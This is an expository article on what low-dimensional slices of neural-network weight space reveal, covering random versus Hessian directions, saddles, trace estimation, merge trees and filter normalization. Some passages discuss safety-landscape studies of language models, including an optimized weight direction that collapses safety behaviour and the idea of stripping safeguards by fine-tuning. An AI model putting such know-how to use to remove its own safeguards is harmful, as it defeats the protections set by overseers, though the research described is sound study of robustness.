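# What low-dimensional slices of weight space can show about a model's behaviour

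## What a slice of weight space is and what people read from it

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of stored numbers called weights. Each possible setting of the weights can be written as a vector θ, which is a point in weight space. This space has one dimension per weight, so it has two dimensions for a toy model with two weights and several billion for a language model. Nobody can visualize a space that large, so researchers take a line or plane through it, called a slice, measure something at points on the slice, and plot the results.

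People usually measure the loss, a single number for how badly the network fits a given set of data. With m examples, L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), where ℓ scores the network's output on input xᵢ against the right answer yᵢ. Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves the weights a short way downhill. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

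A network is trained to a low loss on its training data so that it will generalize, meaning that it will do well on data it never trained on. Much of the interest in slices comes from the hope that the shape of the loss around a trained network reveals something about generalization or, more recently, about safety.

### A landscape with two weights

*Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) uses a model with only two weights, so its whole loss surface can be plotted. The model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and it should output 1 when the input is 1. With squared error, the loss is L = (1 − w₁w₂)². The pairs of weights that give zero loss are those whose product is 1, and they form a hyperbola.

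At the origin, both weights are 0 and the loss is 1. Along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = a, the loss is (1 − a²)², which falls to zero at a = 1 and a = −1, so the origin appears as a local maximum. Along the other diagonal, where w₁ = a and w₂ = −a, the loss is (1 + a²)², and the origin appears as a minimum. If only w₁ varies and w₂ stays at 0, the loss is 1 everywhere and the plot is flat. All three plots are correct slices of the same function through the same point.

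The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are the curvatures along its principal directions. At the origin, the gradient is zero and the eigenvalues are −2 along the ridge-shaped slice and +2 along the valley-shaped one. A point with zero gradient where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle. At a minimum, no small step in any direction lowers the loss. The point (1, 1) is a minimum, with eigenvalue 4 across the hyperbola, where the loss rises steeply, and 0 along it, where the loss stays level.

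Sharpness means how fast the loss rises when the weights move, and flatness is its opposite. Even with two weights, the sharpness of a minimum depends on the direction in which they move. For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion eigenvalues, and we cannot view the whole loss surface to check a slice against it.

### How to make the plot

A one-dimensional slice needs a centre θ and a direction d, which is a vector with one entry per weight:

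f(a) = L(θ + a·d)

A plane needs a second direction e:

f(a, b) = L(θ + a·d + b·e)

The numbers a and b set how far to step. The line between two trained networks θ and θ′ has direction d = θ′ − θ. Then a = 0 gives θ, a = 1 gives θ′, and a = ½ gives their weight-by-weight average.

At each grid point, a program adds a times d and b times e to the centre's weights, runs the resulting network on the chosen data and records the average loss. No training happens during this process. Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *Landscaper*, a software package for this kind of analysis, describe the result as a height map in which every grid point is the model with changed weights.

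Drawing a slice takes many evaluations. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) describes a plot with 40 steps on each of two axes. This makes 1,600 networks, each run on the same 1,024 training images, for a total of over 1.6 million evaluations. At the same resolution, three axes would take 64,000 networks and five would take about 100 million.

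### A short history of reading them

Goodfellow and colleagues asked whether training has to get past a series of bad local minima. For seven kinds of model, they plotted the loss along the straight line from a network's random initial weights to its final trained weights. The loss mostly fell smoothly along this line, with exceptions that included a shallow barrier near the start for one image classifier. They concluded that these tasks "are relatively easy to optimize."

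Later work supports the observation better than the conclusion. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found the same smooth descent on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits. On larger modern networks, the loss stayed high until close to the end of the line. When the line started from weights a little way into training instead of the initial weights, it crossed a loss barrier.

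In *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, Im, Tao and Branson (2016) plotted the loss on surfaces rather than lines. They trained the same network from the same starting weights with different training algorithms, then drew surfaces through the resulting endpoints. A region of high loss separated every pair of endpoints. Each endpoint looked like a minimum on its surface, which they called "suggestive, but *not* conclusive" evidence that it was a minimum in the full space. They were right to be careful, because in the two-weight model the origin looks exactly like a minimum on the valley-shaped slice but is a saddle in the full space.

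The plots most people have seen come from *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017). The paper shows high-resolution planes along two random directions, whose components are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution and then rescaled to suit the size of the network's own weights. The loss surface around a 56-layer image classifier looked like a smooth bowl when the network had skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers) and like a mountain range when it didn't. The paper also reports that flatter-looking minima tended to have lower test error.

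Since then, such plots have become common in applied papers, and people often read a lot into them. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) treats the plot as a sign of whether optimization near the solution is simple or complex. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) takes a rugged plot around an untrained network as evidence of many local minima that can hinder training. A rugged plot can't support that conclusion, because a dip on a slice need not be a minimum of the full loss. It does show that the full loss is not convex (bowl-shaped everywhere), as Li and colleagues point out, because a convex function is convex on every line through it. But the full loss can still curve downward in plenty of other places when a slice looks convex.

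Language models were sliced from the start, since one of the seven models that Goodfellow and colleagues tested was a recurrent network trained on English text. In 2024, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues) introduced a vertical axis that measured safety. It kept the slice formulas but replaced the loss with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model does not refuse. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept the loss. It followed models of 93 and 170 million weights through early training and found that the slice widened along one fixed random direction. It cites Li and colleagues as having shown that random-direction plots reliably capture sharpness. But Li and colleagues made that case for rescaled directions and warned against comparing plots made with plain ones,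 and Zhou and colleagues describe using plain directions. Zhou and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which fell over the same period and are stronger evidence for their conclusion.

### The choices behind a picture

Whoever plots a slice has to choose the centre, the directions, the scaling, the range, the data and the quantity to plot. Changing any of these can change the picture, even though the network stays the same.

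Slices are usually centred on a trained network, which biases the view towards smooth regions. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reports that, for networks trained to satisfy physical equations, the loss surfaces appeared smooth and convex "in the vicinity of the solution." The surface may have a different shape farther away. In the two-weight model, for example, the curvature is positive around a solution but partly negative around the origin, close to where training starts.

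The choice of directions affects what a slice shows. In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss on a random plane through the solution as a control. It hardly changed, though it had varied a lot along the lines they chose. The curvature in a random plane is close to an average over all directions, so the plot can hide directions where the curvature is far from average.

Scaling affects a slice because equivalent networks can have weights of very different sizes. The two-weight model computes the same thing at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), but adding 1 to w₂ raises the loss to 1 in the first case and to 100 in the second. The plotted range also matters. The safety plots of Peng and colleagues are flat near the centre and then rise abruptly, so a plot that ended before the rise would show only a flat line.

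If the batch of examples changed from one grid point to the next, sampling noise would make a smooth surface look rough, so careful recipes use the same batch at every point. The size of the test set also limits the resolution. Peng and colleagues used 80 harmful prompts, so their attack success rate can only change in steps of 1.25 percentage points.

The choice of what to plot may make the biggest difference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, scored each altered model on whether its generated answers were right or safe, and got flat-floored basins with steep walls. When they switched to a benchmark based on the probabilities the model assigns to text, the surface became smooth and continuous. They also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so basins that look equally deep can represent different drops in the raw score.

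The same applies to numbers computed from a slice. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes* (2026) compares two learned controllers, one that balanced a pole on a cart and one that failed to stabilize a spacecraft. It plots the loss of each controller's critic, the network that estimates future cost. The successful controller had a sharpness of about 8 and a low-loss area of 3.5. The failed one had a sharpness of 0.27 and a low-loss area of 20.6, so its landscape looked far flatter and its low-loss region much larger. The paper attributes the large area to several shallow patches that merged below the chosen threshold, and adds that it does not imply a robust solution. The two systems also differ in many ways, which is another reason not to rank them by these numbers.

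### Three kinds of claim

Still, a slice is exact at the points where it is evaluated. If f(0.3) is computed as 0.12, the network with the weights at 0.3 has a loss of 0.12 on the data used. Slices are therefore good evidence for existence claims, meaning claims that some point, path or direction has a given property.

Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, showed that the loss falls steadily along a straight path from the initial to the trained weights, "at least up to the resolution that our experiments investigated." The caveat is there because they tested only some of the points on the path. They checked 200 values along one whole line, then another 200 within its first hundredth and 200 within its last, and found nothing new.

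It is much harder to use a slice to show that something does not exist. In the two-weight model, (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, and the hyperbola connects them at zero loss the whole way. The straight line between them still climbs to a loss of about 0.32 at its midpoint, so a rise along that line does not show that every path between the points must pass through higher loss.

A typical-direction claim is about most directions drawn at random, so testing it requires a sample. Suppose a share p of all directions has some property, such as the loss staying flat for a certain distance. The chance that n independent draws all have it is pⁿ. If all n do, one can say with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.05^(1/n), which is 5% for one direction, 37% for three and 97% for a hundred. Many papers print a single random slice, which is weak evidence about most directions unless there is some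 further reason to think that random directions resemble each other. By contrast, Chen, Wei and colleagues used a sample of 100,000 and concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, unchanged at a perturbation scale of 0.01.

A worst-case claim, such as "No change of this size to the weights will make the model comply with harmful requests", covers every direction, including those that training or an adversary picks. Random slices can't prove such a claim, however many are drawn, because the exceptions may be too rare to turn up. The same team used optimization to find the most damaging direction, held to the same length as the random ones, and every capability they measured collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. One slice can therefore refute a worst-case claim, but proving one requires a mathematical bound that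 holds in all directions at once. This matters in practice because neither fine-tuning (further training on new data) nor someone trying to strip out a model's safeguards moves the weights in a random direction.

### From loss to behaviour

The loss is an average over the data, so very different networks can have the same loss. For example, two classifiers that each get a tenth of the images wrong, with no errors in common, have the same error rate but disagree on a fifth of the images.

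Im and colleagues measured this on real networks. Different training algorithms reached endpoints with similar error rates, about 11%, but pairs of these endpoints labelled about 8% of the validation images differently. Two networks with that error rate can disagree on at most about 22% of images, so these pairs showed more than a third of the possible disagreement. In language models, the output can change even where a plot is perfectly level. Chen, Wei and colleagues note that inside a basin the model's sentences often change structure while the final answer stays correct.

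In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) defined solution density as the probability that a random Gaussian change ε to the weights raises a model's score s by at least a margin m, that is, P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]. This quantity describes typical directions in weight space, and it grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. They then tested 500 perturbed copies of a model on seven tasks and found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. They explained this by proposing that the weight space around large pretrained models is dense with task experts.

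In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains that Gan and Isola obtained by picking the best perturbed copies of a model and letting them vote. They then left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores, again with selection and voting. On most reasoning tasks, this matched or beat perturbing all the weights. The count of helpful random directions may be accurate, but the gains can come from varied outputs and a good way of choosing among them, without experts nearby in weight space.

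## Random directions and what they average away

Most published slices run along random directions. This spares researchers from deciding which directions matter, and it treats every part of weight space alike. But in a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, such as the one in which the loss rises fastest. The curvature along a random direction is therefore close to the average over all directions, which can be small even when the loss curves sharply in some of them.

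### Nearly perpendicular to everything

Dividing a random Gaussian direction by its length gives a unit vector u with N entries. Its overlap with a fixed unit vector v is the dot product u·v, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A Gaussian draw is equally likely to point in any direction, so we can rotate the axes until v is the first one, and the overlap is then the first entry of u. The squares of the N entries add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/N and a typical overlap is about 1/√N. Li and colleagues give the average size as √(2/(πN)), which is about a fifth smaller.

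With two weights, the typical overlap between a random direction u and a fixed direction v is 0.71, so a plot along u usually reflects much of what happens along v. With 7 billion weights, the typical overlap is 0.000012, so moving the model one unit along u typically moves it 0.000012 units along v. The effect of v's curvature on the plot depends on the square of that distance, so it shrinks by a factor of 7 billion.

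Two random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other for the same reason. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, show that when the number of weights N is large, the chance that the overlap exceeds ε is at most √2·exp(−Nε²/2). For 7 billion weights and an overlap of 0.0001, that is less than one in 10¹⁵. Two random draws therefore make a good pair of plotting axes without any correction. The same near-perpendicularity makes a random plane miss nearly all of the path that training takes through weight space.

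### The average eigenvalue

The curvature of a slice at its centre is the second derivative of f(a) = L(θ + a·u) at a = 0, which equals uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian. In terms of the Hessian's eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N and their unit eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N, it is

f″(0) = λ₁(u·v₁)² + λ₂(u·v₂)² + … + λ_N(u·v_N)²

Each squared overlap averages 1/N, so the expected curvature is T/N, where T is the sum of all the eigenvalues. T is also the Hessian's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. In the two-weight model, the average curvature is 2 at the minimum (1, 1). It is zero at the origin, which is not flat but has positive and negative curvatures that cancel.

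Two imaginary networks with a million weights each illustrate how much this averaging can hide. In the first, every eigenvalue is 0.01. In the second, ten eigenvalues are 1,000 and the rest are zero. The expected curvature along a random direction is 0.01 in both, even though the second network's most sharply curved direction has 100,000 times the curvature of any direction in the first. In a random plot such as the one in *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis*, a valley that is narrow in ten directions out of a million would show up only as a slightly higher average curvature.

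The two networks differ in how much their curvature varies between random directions, which repeated draws would show but a single plot can't. Let S be the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Along a raw Gaussian direction, before any rescaling, the curvature has mean T and variance 2S, so its standard deviation is a fraction √(2S)/T of its mean. That fraction is 45% for the network with ten steep directions and 0.14% for the other.

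### How a saddle comes to look like a minimum

Averaging is most misleading when the curvatures differ in sign, which is common. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, reviewing earlier work, note that the Hessian often has negative eigenvalues, consistent with the claim that saddles outnumber minima in high dimensions.

How often a random plane through a saddle looks like a saddle depends on the distribution of the plane's own 2×2 Hessian. If two raw Gaussian directions d and e span the plane, this Hessian has dᵀHd and eᵀHe on the diagonal and dᵀHe off it. The diagonal entries have mean T and variance 2S, where T is the trace of H and S is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The off-diagonal entry has mean 0 and variance S. All three are close to Gaussian if no single eigenvalue dominates.

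The plane's two curvatures are m + r and m − r. Here m is the average of the two diagonal entries, with mean T and variance S. The number r is never negative. It measures how far the curvature varies within the plane, and it is independent of m. The plane looks like a saddle when r is larger than the absolute value of m, because the two curvatures then have opposite signs. For a given m, the chance of this is exp(−m²/2S). Averaging over m gives

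P(looks like a saddle) ≈ (1/√2)·exp(−T²/4S)

For a balanced saddle, with as much upward as downward curvature, T is zero and the probability that a random plane shows a saddle is 71%. The other planes split evenly between apparent minima and apparent maxima. With 1,000 upward and 800 downward directions, all equally curved, T is 200, S is 1,800, and the probability of seeing a saddle drops to about 0.3%.

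In larger spaces, an even smaller imbalance between upward and downward directions can make a saddle look like a minimum. If the loss curves equally sharply in a million directions, upward in 502,000 and downward in 498,000, only 1.3% of random planes look like saddles and nearly all the rest look like minima.

Böttcher and Wheeler tested such cases by simulation, drawing 10,000 random planes through a known saddle of an artificial loss function and computing the two curvatures of each plane. For a saddle with 500 upward and 500 downward directions, about 30% of the planes did not look like saddles, which agrees with the calculated 29%. The first version of their paper put that share at 25%, which is too low. They had fitted a Gaussian to each of the two curvatures and multiplied the probabilities as if the curvatures were independent. But the larger curvature must be positive whenever the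 smaller one is, so the chance that both are positive is just the chance that the smaller one is, about 15%.

With 1,000 upward and 800 downward directions, about 50 of the 10,000 simulated planes (0.5%) looked like saddles, while the formula predicts 27. The gap is wider than chance would normally produce, but by either figure, someone who draws one random plane will almost certainly see a bowl. With 800 upward and 200 downward directions, effectively none of the planes looked like saddles.

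The balanced case also shows that drawing more planes helps only if one computes each plane's curvatures before averaging. When Böttcher and Wheeler did this, one average curvature was positive and the other negative, which correctly indicated a saddle. When they instead averaged the entries of the 2×2 Hessians first, both curvatures tended to zero and the saddle looked flat. Averaging many random plots into one smooth surface therefore removes the saddle along with the noise. Both methods made the 800-to-200 saddle look like a minimum.

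The formula assumes many eigenvalues of comparable size, but in trained networks a few are often much larger than the rest. If there is one huge positive eigenvalue, nearly every random plane has one steep upward curvature. The sign of the other curvature then depends on the remaining eigenvalues. It is negative about as often as the curvature along a random line would be if the huge eigenvalue were zero. That happens in about half of all planes if the positive and negative remaining eigenvalues balance, and in fewer if the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

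### What the trained networks looked like

Böttcher and Wheeler then examined real image classifiers, including two that Li and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small labelled photographs. ResNet-56, a 56-layer classifier with skip connections, has 855,770 weights. After training, the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian was −16.4 and the largest was 5,007.9. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, has about 7 million weights, and its smallest and largest eigenvalues were −109.1 and 1,937.5. Training stops near a point of zero gradient but not exactly on it, so "saddle" here means a point with both positive and negative curvature.

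In random planes with filter normalization, both networks appeared to be at minima. This is unsurprising because, on average, the most negative eigenvalue in ResNet-56 adds about −0.00002 to the curvature along a random unit direction, while the most positive adds about 0.006. When Böttcher and Wheeler instead used the eigenvectors of the two extreme eigenvalues as axes, both plots showed saddles.

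They also looked for the lowest training loss anywhere in each plane. These are their results for five classifiers, with the ratio of the two extreme eigenvalues worked out from their figures:

| Network | Smallest and largest eigenvalue | Ratio of their sizes | Training loss at the centre | Lowest in the random plane | Lowest in the Hessian plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | −16.4; 5,007.9 | 0.3% | 0.000920 | 0.000910 | 0.000875 |
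| DenseNet-121 | −109.1; 1,937.5 | 5.6% | 0.000807 | 0.000803 | 0.0000614 |
| ResNet-56 without skip connections | −39,308.9; 50,064,044 | 0.08% | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| MobileNetV2 | −405.0; 1,061,115 | 0.04% | 0.0493 | 0.0492 | 0.0490 |
| GoogLeNet | −8,208.8; 1,427,483 | 0.6% | 0.0395 | 0.0391 | 0.0391 |

Böttcher and Wheeler cut DenseNet-121's training loss by a factor of 13 by moving 0.2 units along the direction of negative curvature, a drop that could not be seen in the random plane. But the test loss rose from 0.169 to 0.246, and test accuracy fell from 95.63% to 95.32%. The network already classified every training image correctly, so its training loss could fall only if it became more confident. That probably made it more confident in its mistakes on the test images too, and confident mistakes add heavily to the loss.

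The training loss of the other four networks fell by 5% at most, and for GoogLeNet the random plane contained a point as low as any in the Hessian plane. So a random plane can miss a large drop in the loss, but it did so for only one of these five networks, and that drop led to a model that did worse on the test measures.

Small function-fitting networks gave a more favourable result. In *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2024) report training two networks on 50 points of a known curve. The lowest training loss in the Hessian plane was 9% below the lowest in the random plane for the 2-layer network, and 26% below for the 10-layer one. Test loss also fell here, by 1% and 6% respectively. Böttcher and Wheeler add that longer ordinary training might have achieved the same reductions, so the results only weakly support using negative curvature to improve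 models. The lower training losses are still good evidence that the apparent minima were not minima.

### "Are we really seeing convexity?"

Li and colleagues raised this question about their own plots and answered that a convex-looking plot shows only that positive curvatures dominate. That is slightly too strong for a single plot, because even at a saddle where positive and negative curvatures balance exactly, about 15% of random planes look like minima.

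Li and colleagues justified this answer by arguing that the curvatures of a random plot are randomly weighted averages of the full surface's curvatures. Böttcher and Wheeler reject this, saying that the plot's curvatures average the entries of the Hessian rather than its eigenvalues. For a single random direction, Li and colleagues are right, because the formula for f″(0) above is a sum of eigenvalues, each multiplied by a squared overlap. In a plane, the two principal directions depend on the Hessian, so the weights no longer follow the simple distribution that Li and colleagues name. The two papers still agree on everything that matters for reading a plot, and because the weights are never negative, a negative curvature in the plane still proves that the full Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

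Li and colleagues also computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian at every point of their plots and mapped the ratio of the two absolute values in colour. Few users of their method have repeated this check. A high ratio in a convex-looking region would have meant that the plot was hiding strong negative curvature. The convex-looking regions had low ratios, and the chaotic regions contained large negative curvatures. Over a large part of the paper's DenseNet plot, the negative eigenvalues were less than 1% of the size of the positive ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the plots had missed no major non-convex features.

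Böttcher and Wheeler's eigenvalues for DenseNet-121 give a ratio of 5.6% at the centre. The two figures could both be right, since "a large part of the plot" may leave out the centre, and the ratio also depends on the data and settings used in each calculation. But the centre is the trained network, the only point on the plot that anyone would use, and the negative curvature there, relative to the positive, was at least five times as strong as the lower figure suggests.

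It is also doubtful that a ratio of extremes is the right measure. It compares how sharply the loss bends in two directions, so a small ratio doesn't rule out a long, gentle descent. It also doesn't show how many directions lead downward. The ratio at the centre doesn't track how rugged the plot looks either. ResNet-56 without skip connections, whose plot looked like a mountain range, has a ratio of 0.08% there, lower than the smooth-looking version with skip connections. Li and colleagues' map is still much better evidence than a random plot alone, because it comes from the full Hessian. It supports the claim that their convex-looking regions contain little negative curvature relative to the positive, but not the claim that the centre is a minimum.

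### What random slices measure well

A random slice is poor for detecting saddles but works well for estimating the trace of the Hessian H, because its expected curvature equals the trace (or the trace divided by N, the number of parameters, for unit directions). Statisticians have long used this fact in Hutchinson's method, which averages zᵀHz over many random vectors z whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

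Böttcher and Wheeler show how to estimate the trace from plots alone. They evaluated the loss at 50 equally spaced points along a random line, from a = −0.05 to a = 0.05, fitted a parabola, and used its curvature as the estimate. On their artificial saddles, where the true traces were 0 and 600, these estimates converged about as fast as Hutchinson's. The method avoids second derivatives, but it can be less accurate because the user has to choose a range short enough for the loss to look like a parabola and enough points to fit one.

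The number of draws matters more than the method. For the artificial saddle with 500 directions of each sign, a single draw is typically off by √(2S), or about 45. Some of Böttcher and Wheeler's averages were still off by more than 20 after a few dozen random planes, and keeping the error within about 2 to 4 took between 1,000 and 10,000 planes. These errors hardly matter if the true trace is 600, but if it is zero, one or two random slices could as easily suggest a bowl as a hill.

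Traces measured on trained networks can be small or negative. The *Landscaper* paper (Chen, Hadler and colleagues) reports traces for two kinds of network, SchNet and DimeNet++, each trained to predict ten properties of molecules. Ten of the twenty traces are negative. The largest in magnitude is −8,611, so the loss along a random line through that network would, on average, curve downward, as if training had stopped near a maximum.

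The paper also uses the trace to predict accuracy, but its conclusion seems to have the wrong sign. It reports a correlation of −0.77 between the difference in trace and the difference in performance, and concludes that smaller traces go with higher accuracy. Subtracting DimeNet++'s published figures from SchNet's for both trace and performance does give −0.77, but performance is measured as error, where lower is better. The negative correlation therefore means that the network with the larger trace tended to have the smaller error. The ten errors are also in different units, so ranking their differences against each other doesn't mean much. The trace is a well-defined quantity that random slices estimate properly, but that doesn't establish whether it predicts anything useful.

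Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using the flatness of a random plot to judge how well a network will generalize, because large curvatures of opposite sign can cancel and leave the plot flat. This can happen when the trace is near zero. In a network like the imaginary one with ten steep directions, the plot looks flat instead because a few very large curvatures are averaged with a great many small ones.

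### Plotting along Hessian directions

If random directions miss the extremes of curvature, we can find the directions where those extremes occur and plot along them. This requires only products of the Hessian with vectors, not the full matrix, which for ResNet-56 would have more than 700 billion entries. The product of the Hessian with a vector v is the gradient of a single number, the dot product of v with the gradient of the loss. Software that computes gradients can therefore compute it too, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

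Böttcher and Wheeler's procedure first finds the eigenvalue of largest size with the Lanczos method, which refines the idea that repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian turns it towards the eigenvector with that eigenvalue. For ResNet-56 this gives 5,007.9. The procedure then subtracts that number from every eigenvalue, so that the most negative one, −16.4, becomes −5,024.3 and is now the largest in size. The Lanczos method can then find it, and adding 5,007.9 back recovers the original value. Because this small eigenvalue is calculated as the difference between two large ones, the calculation has to be precise. For MobileNetV2 in the table above, an error of 0.04% in the large numbers would be enough to obscure the small eigenvalue.

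The number of multiplications depends on the desired accuracy and how the eigenvalues are spread. Chen, Hadler and colleagues report that finding three eigenvectors took 110 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, and computing a two-dimensional plot took another 73 seconds.

The choice of eigenvectors makes a big difference. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026), a paper on language models, perturbs the weights along the top two eigenvectors, on the grounds that random, filter-normalized directions often miss the sharpest changes. This is a sound way to look for sharpness at the centre. But if both top eigenvalues are positive, as one would expect near the end of training, the plot will show a bowl even if the loss falls in other directions. For Böttcher and Wheeler's DenseNet-121, a plane along the top two eigenvectors would probably have shown an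 apparent minimum, steeper than the one in the random plane.

*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses the eigenvectors of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, as Böttcher and Wheeler do, but around a point known to be a global minimum. No eigenvalue can be negative there, so the plot's axes are the steepest and flattest directions. Moving along the flattest direction can shift weight from one layer to the next without changing what the network computes. In the two-weight model, the corresponding axes at (1, 1) run across the hyperbola and along it.

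A Hessian plane shows two directions out of perhaps a million, chosen because they are unusual, so it can show that the loss falls in some direction but not how the loss behaves in typical ones. Someone who saw only the Hessian plot of ResNet-56 would overestimate how fragile the network is. The eigenvectors also describe curvature only at the centre, so they may be a poor guide to what happens after a long step. In language models, researchers have found the most damaging directions by optimization instead. The eigenvectors depend on the data as well. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* uses the same subset of examples to find its axes and to plot the loss, so its plots show the sharpest directions for those examples, but not necessarily for others.

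Plots along the top Hessian eigenvectors are also hard to compare across training. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) points out that the space spanned by these eigenvectors stays fairly stable during training, but the individual eigenvectors may rotate within it or swap places. If a network is plotted at two stages, each time along its current top two eigenvectors, the axes may have changed between the plots, so a valley that seems to have widened may be a different one. Using the same axes for both stages avoids this, but those axes are then no longer the sharpest directions at one of the stages.

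### More than two directions

Two directions are too few, however they are chosen, so some researchers have tried using more, without plotting the loss surface directly. Geniesse and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, drew higher-dimensional slices as diagrams showing only which low-loss regions exist and how they join. They found simpler structures for better-performing models. *Landscaper* develops this approach into a software package that evaluates the loss on a grid along two to five Hessian eigenvectors and summarizes the result with a merge tree.

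A merge tree records how regions of low loss appear and join as a threshold rises from below the lowest loss on the grid. When the threshold reaches a local minimum, a new region appears and starts a branch. When two regions meet, at the lowest pass between them, their branches join. A minimum's persistence is the height from it to the pass where its branch joins another. Persistence is large for a deep basin behind a high pass and small for a dip caused by noise. The method doesn't require looking at a surface, so it works in five dimensions as well as in two.

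The package condenses the tree into a score called SMAD, the saddle-minimum average distance. If the grid has G points and m basins, and basin i has persistence pᵢ and covers wᵢ points, then

SMAD = (1/m) · Σ (pᵢ/R)·(wᵢ/G)

where R is the range of loss values on the grid. Chen, Hadler and colleagues read a low score as a smooth landscape. The formula doesn't always bear this out. Suppose that the grid splits into m basins of equal size, each half as deep as the full range. The score is then 0.5/m, which is 0.25 for two basins and 0.005 for a hundred. A surface full of deep pits counts as far smoother than one with two.

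In the paper's own tests, the score mostly worked as intended. Among three small image classifiers, the well-trained one scored 0.130, one with too little training scored 0.234, and one that had memorized 1,000 images scored 0.294. Adding skip connections to a 20-layer network lowered the average score about fortyfold, but the standard deviation across runs without skip connections was larger than their average score.

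The best argument for the approach comes from MultiBERTs, a family of language models saved at many stages of training. Between 20,000 and 40,000 training steps, the Hessian trace of one of these models rose from 534 to 5,413, while its SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065. The higher trace indicates that the model had moved to a much sharper point, yet its contour plot had become more regular, with a single cohesive basin. These results are compatible because the trace describes curvature at one point, while the merge tree describes how regions connect across the whole grid. The evidence covers only one phase of one training run, on a grid of 11 by 11 points.

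Chen, Hadler and colleagues also tried to predict how well six networks for chemical reactions would do on data unlike their training data. The six scores ranked the networks almost in order of their errors, with a correlation of 0.93. They advise caution because the sample is small. The six networks are also variants of one model, with different data augmentation and input features, so it is harder to know whether the result would hold for other architectures.

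Their clearest finding about slices is that, in some of the same chemistry models, basins that looked separate in a three-dimensional slice belonged to one connected valley in five dimensions. They call the three-dimensional barriers artifacts of using too few dimensions. This is sound, because a path that exists in a slice also exists in any larger slice that contains it, and the extra dimensions can open new paths around a barrier. Adding dimensions can therefore remove barriers but not create them, so the barriers that remain in five dimensions could also disappear in a larger slice.

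Plotting the loss on a grid took 73 seconds in two dimensions and 927 in three. Higher-dimensional grids therefore tend to be coarser, and a narrow ridge can fit between neighbouring grid points without raising the loss at any of them. If a barrier seems to vanish in five dimensions, there may be a real path around it, or the barrier may lie between grid points. Evaluating the loss at many closely spaced points along the supposed path would show which explanation is right.

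## Filter normalization, what it corrects and what it leaves

As the two-weight model showed, networks that compute the same function can have weights of very different sizes, so a step of the same length can change one copy of a model much more than another. Li and colleagues introduced filter normalization, which scales each step to the size of the weights it alters. This removes some, but not all, of the distortion.

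### Same function, different weights

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by 10 therefore multiplies its output by 10. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. For an input of 1, it adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the network's output. Weights of 20 and 0.3 also add 6, and the two settings produce the same result for every other input. But adding 1 to the outgoing weight raises the unit's contribution for an input of 1 to 8 in the first case and to 26 in the second.

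Batch normalization lets weights be rescaled even more freely, because no other weight has to change in compensation. A batch-normalization layer takes a unit's values across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. If a unit's values for three images are 1, 2 and 3, they normalize to about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 changes the values to 10, 20 and 30, which normalize to the same three numbers. Only the direction of the incoming weight vector affects the result. A perpendicular step of length 1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 10 by only about 6 degrees, so a network with larger weights will look flatter when the steps are the same length.

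### Sharp copies of good networks

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this freedom to challenge the idea that flat minima explain good generalization. They took a ReLU network with two layers of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, multiplied θ₁ by a positive number α and divided θ₂ by α. The new network computes the same function, so it generalizes equally well. But in its Hessian, the second derivatives within the first layer are divided by α², and those within the second layer are multiplied by α².

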